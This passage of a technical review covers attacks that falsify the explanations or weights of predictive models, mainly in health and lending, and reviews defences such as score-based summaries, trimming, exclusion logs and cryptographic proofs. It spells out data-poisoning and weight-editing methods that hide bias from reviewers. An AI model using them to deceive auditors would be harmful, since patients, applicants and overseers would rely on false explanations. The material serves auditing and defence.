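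Karikari's attacks also change the prediction, but *Interpretation Attacks and Defenses on Predictive Models Using Electronic Health Records* (Razmi, Lou and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks that change only the explanation and keep the predicted class the same. The study used intensive-care records from MIMIC-III, a large hospital database, with 19 measurements such as heart rate and temperature over 48 hours. Of the patients, 3,177 died and 30,344 survived. The model, RETAIN, is a recurrent neural network that predicts whether a patient will die and calculates how much each measurement at each hour contributed to the prediction.

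For a patient's record X, the attack looks for an altered record X̃ that minimises

α × (distance between the new explanation and a target) + γ × (total change to the record) + β × (penalty for changing the class)

The target explanation can be another patient's or the average for patients in the other class. Whenever the predicted class flips during the search, the algorithm halves α and doubles β until the original class returns. The changes it finds are few but large, and fall mostly in the last hours of the record, which the model weights most heavily. A larger γ keeps the changes smaller but leaves the explanation further from the target. RADAR, a detector built for attacks that change the predicted class, caught all such attacks on RETAIN but far fewer of these, which change the explanation and preserve the class.

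RETAIN's explanations look like those of a linear model, since each contribution is a coefficient times a recorded value. But the network computes the coefficients from each patient's whole record, so editing a few entries can change the contributions of many others. In a logistic regression the coefficients are the same for everyone, so an attacker can give a patient a chosen set of contributions only by setting every feature to the value that produces its contribution. To copy another patient's explanation, the attacker has to match that patient's record on every feature with a nonzero weight, which also makes the predicted risk the same. The attack by Razmi and colleagues is therefore strong evidence about attention-based networks, but it would be much more constrained on a logistic regression.

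### Poisoning in large health datasets

In a 2026 threat analysis, *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues argue that training on millions of records, as hospitals often do, does not protect a model from poisoned data. Drawing on 41 security studies, they report that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a medical AI system whatever the size of the dataset, typically with a success rate of at least 60%. The attacker could be a radiology technician or a data analyst with ordinary access to the records. Their eight attack scenarios are hypothetical and concern image classifiers, language models and systems that learn by trial and error.

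Changing most weights in a linear model takes more planted records when the dataset is larger. In the earlier regression with two highly correlated features, six planted records among a thousand reversed the sign of a weight. Among a million records, it would take about 6,000. Many of the attacks Abtahi and colleagues describe are different because they train a network to respond to a trigger that hardly ever occurs in genuine records, so those records don't correct the response. A linear model has the same weakness when a feature is rare. If no genuine patient has a particular diagnosis code, the planted records alone determine its weight, however many other records there are.

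### Law students and a biased bail model

An altered explanation also has to convince its reader. In *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021) argue that an attacker's best strategy depends on the reader's expertise, the kind of task and the purpose of the explanation. In one of their scenarios, a doctor has already made a wrong diagnosis and the attacker gets the model to confirm it. They discuss explanations of single predictions, but an altered table of weights could also confirm a reader's mistake. For example, a reviewer who wrongly believes that a drug is protective is unlikely to question a negative weight for it.

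Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, recruited 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, and asked them which of 37 features a model should and should not use to predict whether a defendant would flee or reoffend. The students' clear choices were to leave out race and gender and to include earlier jail terms and failures to appear in court.

Using records of about 32,000 defendants, the researchers then built a model that did the opposite. It used race and gender, ignored the two features that the students wanted, and was right 83% of the time. It consisted of nested if-then rules, so people could read it directly, but the researchers treated it as a black box and also wrote three explanations of it, again as if-then rules. Each of 41 students saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the underlying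 model enough to deploy it:

| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail terms and missed court dates | Agreement with the model | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second explanation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

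The students' reasons fit these figures, since their trust depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the explanations. Lakkaraju and Bastani had warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

The groups had only about ten people each. The 9.1% is one student out of 11, and the 88% is probably eight out of nine. A difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand such experiments, so the main effect is convincing, but its size is uncertain. The exact 95% interval for the 88% runs from 52% to almost 100%. The gap between 70% and 88% is too small to show that mentioning the desired features added anything. The first survey may also have exaggerated the effect by making the students think about forbidden features before they judged the model.

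The misleading explanations were possible because other features carry much of the same information as race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove a bound on how much agreement with the black box is lost when an explanation leaves out such forbidden features. Suppose the best unrestricted explanation disagrees with the black box on 1% of cases, and the best model without the forbidden features disagrees with it on 2%. If explaining that second model without the forbidden features loses no further agreement, some acceptable-looking explanation disagrees with the black box on at most 1% + 2 × 2% = 5% of cases. In their simplest example, two features are always equal. The black box uses the forbidden one and the explanation uses the permitted one, so their predictions always match.

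In a smaller follow-up, six of the remaining students could ask for different explanations of the same model, such as one that broke down its behaviour by race. Only one of the six trusted the model.

### Clinicians and a biased diagnostic model

The largest experiment with medical readers is a randomised trial by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. They judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be the cause.

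They first saw two patients without any help from AI, and diagnosed them with an accuracy of 73.0%. They then saw six patients with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The trial randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see explanations as well, in the form of highlighted areas on the X-ray, while the other 231 saw only the predictions. The table gives the change in accuracy from the baseline, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals:

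| | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, explanations improved accuracy by 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The trial did not show that explanations help clinicians resist a biased model, but it also did not rule out a useful effect, since a 7.2-point gain would offset well over half of the harm from that model.

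According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations in the trial openly highlighted irrelevant details, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The trial therefore tested whether clinicians notice a visible fault. A misleading table of weights would hide the fault, which should make it harder to notice, but the trial had no group in which to measure how much harder.

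Other research on medical images also suggests that explanations do little for accuracy. A 2026 systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first without AI (82.5% accuracy), then with an AI prediction (87.7%), and finally with a highlighted image as well (88.5%). The last increase was not statistically significant. Because the conditions always came in that order, practice might explain some of the first increase.

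Clinicians may still like explanations that do not improve their decisions. In another of the eight studies, 97 clinicians from several specialties rated highlighted images highly for clarity and trust, but this was only a survey. A third study compared three kinds of explanation in 118 people without medical expertise, and counterfactual explanations scored best on understanding, trust and satisfaction.

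### From rules and images to tables of weights

The law students reacted to whether race appeared at all. A table of weights usually lists every feature, so a developer who wants to reassure readers has to give race a small weight or remove it and shift its effect to other features. A table without race would look most like the explanations the students trusted. A small weight might reassure readers less, since the JPMorgan survey found that people judge the direction of an effect much better than its size. Some readers might object to any positive weight on race, however close to zero.

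The students who trusted the bail model saw rules that did not include race and concluded that the model did not use race, but it did. A reader who draws the same conclusion from a linear model with a weight of zero on race is correct. That reader would be mistaken, however, to infer that the model treats racial groups alike. The experiment does not show how many people would make that inference.

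The clinicians in the vignette trial were diagnosing individual patients, not deciding whether a hospital should use the model. If clinicians make little use of accurate explanations at the bedside, falsifying those explanations may do little extra harm there. A committee that approves a risk score has more time, and the weights may be its main evidence about how the score works. The asthma case shows that such readers can catch a dangerous weight, but a single case does not establish how often they do.

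Researchers could test that kind of reader with a fairly simple experiment. They would train a logistic regression with a dangerous weight like the one on asthma, then make a second version with almost the same accuracy in which most of that weight has moved to inhaler prescriptions. They would randomly give each reviewer one of the two weight tables and ask whether they would approve the model, and why. If 70% of reviewers rejected the first version and 50% rejected the second, a study with about 93 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each group would be less than half the size of the group of clinicians who saw explanations in the vignette trial.

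## Detecting and limiting manipulated weights

An accuracy test, usually a reviewer's first check, stops none of the attacks described so far. Accuracy depends only on the predictions, and the bank that adds a tax feature changes none of them, so no number of test applicants would expose it. Other attacks lower accuracy slightly, like the hidden entries that took a logistic regression from 83.6% to 83.1%. With a separate test sample for each model, a reviewer would need about 87,000 records per sample for an 80% chance of telling those two figures apart. In practice, the reviewer has only the altered model and doesn't know what accuracy the unaltered one would have reached.

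Each kind of attack calls for a different check:

| Attack | Effect on accuracy | Check that can expose or limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact edits using redundant features | None | Summaries that depend only on the scores |
| Approximate edits after training | Slight loss | Recalculating the conditions for lowest loss |
| Choosing among many honest models | None, or a gain | An analysis plan fixed in advance |
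| Planted or altered records | Often slight loss | Robust fitting, refitting on independent data |
| Excluded records | Often slight loss | A log of exclusions |
| Publishing weights the software does not use | None | Test queries, cryptographic proofs |

### Summaries that depend only on the scores

The Haufe pattern stays the same whenever the scores do, because Cov(x)·w equals Cov(x, s):

a = Cov(x)·w/Var(s) = Cov(x, s)/Var(s)

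*Frame-invariant topological representations of trabecular bone microarchitecture for strength prediction* (2025) uses patterns to interpret a ridge regression and warns that the patterns' entries are not causal effects.

Suppose income in the loan example has a standard deviation of 0.2 and no relation to gender. Under the original weights, the covariance of income with the score is 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004. Under the altered weights of 400.1 for income and −1000 for taxes, the covariance is 400.1 × 0.04 − 1000 × 0.016, which is also 0.004. Correlations are easier to compare because they do not depend on units. Whichever weights the bank publishes, the score's correlation is almost 1 with gender and 0.02 with both income and taxes.

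Correlations also suit linear SVMs better. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* converts SVM weights into patterns before interpreting them, but omits the division by Var(s). Doubling all of an SVM's weights would double every entry in that version of the pattern without changing any predicted class or the correlations.

Anders and colleagues propose a different summary, which removes from the weights any part that has no effect on real records. In the loan data, every applicant satisfies n·x = 0 with n = (0, 0.4, −1), so adding a multiple of n to the weights changes nothing. The projection subtracts whatever multiple of n the weights contain:

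Pw = w − n(n·w)/(n·n)

Here n·n is 1.16. For the original weights, n·w is 0.04, and for the altered ones it is 1160.04:

original: (0.9, 0.1, 0) − 0.0345 × (0, 0.4, −1) = (0.9, 0.086, 0.034)

altered: (0.9, 400.1, −1000) − 1000.0345 × (0, 0.4, −1) = (0.9, 0.086, 0.034)

Gender again has by far the largest weight. An attacker who preserves every score can't change this result, because two sets of weights that give the same scores differ only in directions that the projection removes.

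For a table with a dozen features, a standard matrix decomposition finds those directions. Images are harder because the data lie on a curved surface. Anders and colleagues estimated the surface around each image from its nearest neighbours or, for one dataset, with neural networks, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They also trained image classifiers to manipulate the projected explanations directly. These attacks were much less successful than attacks on ordinary explanations, even after they more than doubled the emphasis on fooling the explanation.

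Projected weights still need careful reading because they depend on the units. If the auditor standardises the features first, income and taxes get equal weights instead of income getting most of the weight. A projected weight can also have a sign that it had in neither published model. In the blood-lipid example, both sets of weights project to 0.013 for LDL, −0.017 for HDL, 0.003 for triglycerides and −0.003 for total cholesterol. Total cholesterol had a weight of zero in one table and 0.010 in the other, but its negative projected weight makes it look slightly protective.

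The pattern's main weakness is that it doesn't show which features the model uses. If a lender drops gender but keeps occupation, gender will probably still be correlated with the score and so appear in the pattern. The pattern can also miss a feature the model uses, as it does with sex in the blood-marker example. A reviewer should read the pattern next to the weights and ask the developer to explain any large disagreement. The reviewer also has to choose the records, because a vendor who supplies them controls the covariances.

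Both summaries change when predictions change, but the pattern changes only gradually. If the old and new scores have a correlation of ρ, no feature's correlation with the score can change by more than √(2(1 − ρ)). In the earlier regression with two features correlated at 0.95, the attacker changed the weights from 0.4 and 0.4 to −0.1 and 0.875, and the old and new scores had a correlation of 0.98. The limit is therefore 0.2, and the first feature's correlation with the score falls from 0.99 to 0.94. The pattern still shows a strong positive association for this feature, even though its weight is now negative.

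The projection doesn't change the weights in that example, because the two features are not exactly redundant. An auditor could ignore the direction in which they differ, since it accounts for only 2.5% of their total variance. Both models would then have nearly equal weights of about 0.4. But a direction with little variance can still help predict the outcome, for example when one sensor is used to cancel the noise in another.

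### A review procedure

A review works best if it starts before the developer sees any outcomes. The developer first registers a plan that fixes the features, their units, the handling of missing values, the penalty and the reasons for excluding records, and this reduces the analyst's 3,072 possible logistic regressions to one.

The plan can also fix the signs of some weights or limit how many features have nonzero weights. In the two-feature regression, requiring a non-negative first weight prevents the sign flip, but the attacker can still lower the weight to zero, which reduces the explained variance only from 62.4% to 60.8%. A sign rule can hide a fault in the data. If the developers of the pneumonia model had forced the asthma weight to be positive or zero, the doctors might have missed the problem. Reviewers should therefore see the unconstrained weights too. A limit on the number of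 features leaves less room for large weights that cancel each other out, but the developer can still choose which of two similar features to keep.

The developer should also log where each record came from and why any record was left out. A reviewer can then restore the excluded records and refit the model, or refit it without each contributor in turn. If one clinic supplied all six planted records that reversed a weight's sign, refitting without that clinic restores the original sign. The developer should also log the number of missing values, because an attacker can change the weights by hiding entries without forging any.

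A reviewer who has the training records can test whether the weights they receive have the lowest loss. For a logistic regression without a penalty, with outcomes coded as 1 and 0, the sum of (p_i − y_i)x_i must be zero, which is the same condition used earlier for planted records.

For a yes-or-no feature, this means the predicted risks of the patients who have it must add up to the number of those patients who had the event. If 6 of 120 patients with asthma died, their risks must add up to 6. A spreadsheet is enough to check this for every feature. With a penalty of λ‖w‖², the two totals should differ by a known multiple of the feature's weight. Approximate edits made after training will usually fail the test, even when accuracy has hardly changed. The bank's exact edit passes an unpenalised test because it leaves every predicted risk unchanged. Weights produced by normal training on poisoned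 data also pass.

The reviewer can next check for collinearity using variance inflation factors. If tax bills differ from 40% of income by a standard deviation of 0.01, the factor is 65 for both income and taxes and 1 for gender. Many analysts investigate values above 5 or 10. The factor depends only on the features, so it shows where an attacker could move weight but not whether anyone did. The reviewer can then look at the effect of changing the collinear features together. In the loan model with weights of 0.9 on gender, 1.3 on income and −3 on taxes, an extra 0.1 of income brings 0.04 of extra tax, so the score rises by 0.13 − 0.12 = 0.01. Changing gender from −1 to 1 raises it by 1.8.

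The reviewer can also use the earlier formula for δ_max to calculate how far each weight could move within the loss tolerance. For logistic regression, the Hessian in that formula depends on the features and predicted risks but not on the outcomes, so the reviewer can calculate it using unlabelled data from patients at their own hospital. If the range includes both positive and negative values, predictive performance does not strongly support the published sign.

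Finally, someone should refit the model on data that the developer did not collect. In the logistic version of the two-feature example, planted records lowered a weight from 0.3 to −0.1. Refitting on 1,000 independent patients would give an estimate with a standard error of 0.2, too imprecise to contradict the published weight. With 10,000 patients, the 95% interval would run from about 0.17 to 0.43 and exclude the published weight. This would give readers a better estimate of the weight, but it would not prove tampering, because the original 1,000 patients could have produced a negative weight by chance, and patients and treatments differ between hospitals.

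### Fitting a model despite planted records

A model's developer may be honest but have to use records from people who are not. TRIM, the defence that Jagielski and colleagues designed for linear regression, tries to fit the model without the planted records. The user supplies the full set of N records and the number p that an attacker may have planted:

1. Choose N − p records at random and fit the model to them.
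2. Calculate the residual of every record, including those left out.
3. Keep the N − p records with the smallest residuals and refit the model.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops falling.

The procedure always ends, because each round lowers the loss or leaves it the same and there are finitely many subsets. It took at most a few dozen rounds in the experiments. However, it can stop at a subset that is not the best.

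Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM with ridge regression and the lasso on three datasets, which recorded doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 5,700 patients, interest rates on loans, and the sale prices of 1,460 houses. The attacker controlled up to 20% of the training records and tried to make the predictions as inaccurate as possible. Without a defence, the strongest attack multiplied the mean squared error by as much as 156. With the lasso, the median change in a patient's predicted warfarin dose was 139%.

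With TRIM, the error stayed within 1% of the error of a model trained on clean data, except for one housing result where it was 6% lower. Standard robust methods did much worse. On the housing data, Huber regression, which gives less influence to records with large residuals, had more than three times the error of an undefended ridge regression. The planted records resembled real ones too closely for Huber regression to treat them as outliers. TRIM was also fast, averaging 0.02 seconds on the housing data.

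These results concern predictions, and good predictions don't guarantee the right weights. In the two-feature regression with a correlation of 0.95, a 1% rise in error is enough to move a weight by 0.2. Jagielski and colleagues also prove a bound on the error of a model fitted to the best possible subset. If the attacker adds one record for every five clean ones, that model's error on at least 80% of the clean records is at most 1.25 times the clean model's training loss. In the two-feature regression, if the error on all the clean records rose by 25%, a weight of 0.4 could end up anywhere from about −0.6 to 1.4.

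Whether TRIM would restore a weight depends on how extreme the planted records are. Six records at (3, 0) with an outcome of −3 lowered the first weight in that regression to −0.1. Even after the attack, their residuals are more than four times the typical size, so TRIM would remove them if the user set p to 6. The attacker could get the same weights with 54 milder records at (1, 0) with an outcome of −1. About 150 of the 1,000 genuine records would then have larger residuals than the planted ones, so with p set to 54, TRIM would discard genuine records and keep the planted ones.

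Logistic regression makes trimming even harder. In the earlier example, the attacker planted healthy patients with a high value on the first feature. After the attack, the model gives each of them a risk of 43%, so their log-loss is 0.56, compared with an average of about 0.65 for genuine patients. Sorting by loss would therefore rank the planted patients as more trustworthy than most of the genuine ones.

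TRIM discards p records even when nobody has planted any. These are the records the model predicts worst, and they may belong to a small group of patients with an unusual response to treatment. A developer who uses TRIM should list the discarded records in the exclusion log.

*With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) presents a stronger attack on linear regression. The attack chooses each new record to increase the loss on the whole training set, including the records already planted. With 20% poisoning, it caused a larger error than the earlier attack in all 16 combinations of dataset and regression method. On bike-rental data with ordinary least squares, for example, the error was 0.16, compared with 0.04 under the earlier attack.

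There is only weak evidence that TRIM withstood this attack. Wen and colleagues report that, on the datasets they poisoned, the records TRIM kept had a lower error than the clean data. But TRIM keeps the records with the smallest residuals, so their average error would be low whether or not it had excluded the poisoned ones.

Wen and colleagues also propose a replacement, Proda, which draws many small random groups of records and fits a model to each. For each model, it keeps the records that fit best, refits, and then selects the version with the lowest error. With enough groups, at least one is almost certain to contain no planted records. If 20% of the records are planted and each group has five records, 29 groups reduce the chance of failure to one in 100,000. But each group must have more records than the model has features. A model with 50 features needs groups of at least 51 records,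 and about a million groups to match that chance of failure. Wen and colleagues tested the defences with only three to eight features.

### Bounds for linear classifiers

Another approach is to calculate how much poisoning a dataset could withstand. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who can only change labels and wants to change how one person is classified. They define robustness as the smallest number of label changes after which some linear classifier fits every training label and gives that person the desired class. They prove that computing this number exactly is NP-complete, so a fast exact method for large datasets is unlikely to exist.

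The tool RobustRange calculates bounds instead. For the lower bound, it splits the data into small parts, finds the exact number for each part with an optimisation program, and adds up the results. The sum is valid because a classifier for the whole dataset also has to fit each part. For the upper bound, it adds many copies of the target person with the desired label, trains a classifier, and counts how many of the original labels that classifier gets wrong.

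On 15 datasets, the average upper bound ranged from about 1% to 32% of the training labels. In one case, changing two labels made a linear classifier misclassify a handwritten 0 as a 4. The lower bounds were much less informative. For 80,136 census records, the average upper bound was 2,542 labels and the average lower bound was 87. The lower bound was zero for at least half of the people tested.

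Even a high lower bound would not guarantee safety. The definition requires the classifier to fit every label after the attack, but ordinary training allows some errors, so fewer changes may be enough. Noisy labels raise the number of changes required, because no linear classifier fits them all even before an attack, so they can make a dataset look more robust than it is.

The bounds concern one person's predicted class, not the weights. One could adapt the optimisation program to weights by replacing the condition on that person with the condition that weight j is negative, but Gupta and colleagues did not test this. For the invented patients at (2, 1), (1, 2), (−2, −1) and (−1, −2), the answer would be zero label changes, because the weights (3, −1) already classify everyone correctly.

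### Adversarial training

A common form of adversarial training moves every feature of every training record by up to a fixed amount η in the direction that increases the loss most. For a linear classifier, this lowers the quantity ys in the loss by η times the sum of the absolute weights, so the log-loss becomes

log(1 + e^(−ys + η(|w₁| + |w₂| + …)))

The extra term works much like a lasso penalty. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2018) shows that if the features are independent within each class, training tends to shrink the weight of any feature whose association with the outcome is weaker than η.

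In logistic regressions that identify poisonous mushrooms and spam, adversarial training concentrated the explanations in fewer features. The Gini index of the features' contributions, which is higher when a few features account for most of the explanation, rose by 0.07 for mushrooms and 0.12 for spam, and accuracy fell by 1.5% and 0.9%. A lasso penalty raised the index almost as much, by 0.06 and 0.10.

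Concentrating weight on fewer features shortens an explanation but doesn't make it much harder to manipulate. The lasso penalty discourages large weights that cancel. The absolute weights in the bank's altered model add up to 1,401, compared with 1 in the original, so changing each feature by 0.01 could move the score by 14. A reviewer can detect such a model by testing it on slightly altered applicant data. But the penalty hardly affects how a model divides weight between similar features. If two features are nearly identical, weights of 0.4 and 0.4 incur the same penalty as 0.8 and 0, so an attacker can choose which feature seems to matter. In the PDF malware experiments, poisoning also disrupted the lasso more easily than ridge regression.

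Chalasani and colleagues prove that, for linear classifiers, adversarial training is equivalent to training with a penalty on unstable explanations. An explanation is stable if a small change to a person's inputs has little effect on it. The result does not cover an attacker who changes the training data or the weights.

### Proofs that the explanation matches the model

A company can also use one model for its decisions and take its explanations from another. If it publishes all the weights of a logistic regression and lets people query the software, they can check whether the software uses those weights. A model with d features has d + 1 unknown numbers, so d + 1 suitable queries determine all of them. In the diabetes model, for instance, raising only glucose from 6.0 to 7.0 takes the risk from 31% to 52%, which implies a glucose weight of about 0.9. Separating the weights of redundant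 features such as income and taxes requires queries with combinations of values that no real applicant would have.

Queries can't establish whether a company has manipulated its weights if it keeps them secret or switches models between customers. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) offers a cryptographic solution. The company first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to its weights without revealing them. It then sends each customer a prediction, a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the explanation came from the committed model but doesn't reveal the model.

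LIME relies on random samples around the customer's data, and a company could pick samples that give a convenient explanation. To prevent this, *ExpProof* has the company and the customer each contribute a random number, so neither controls the samples. LIME also solves a lasso problem, which would be slow to repeat inside a proof, so the proof instead uses a standard bound to show that the company's solution is close to the best one.

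Yadav and colleagues tested the system on small neural networks and random forests trained on three income and credit datasets. For the neural networks with standard LIME, generating a proof took at most about a minute and a half, and checking it took about a tenth of a second. A logistic regression should require less computation, since its weights are already the explanation and the proof would not need LIME.

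Such a proof can't help when the misleading weights are the real ones. The bank could commit to its altered loan model and truthfully prove that the weights are 0.9, 400.1 and −1000. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not stop a company from training a biased model to produce harmless explanations. They suggest proofs of training as a remedy, which show that a stated algorithm produced the committed weights from committed data. These proofs could expose edits made after training or a hidden penalty on the explanation, but a model trained on a poisoned dataset would still pass. To prevent selective exclusions as well, the company would have to commit to the raw records before anyone analysed them and prove every step from those records to the final weights.
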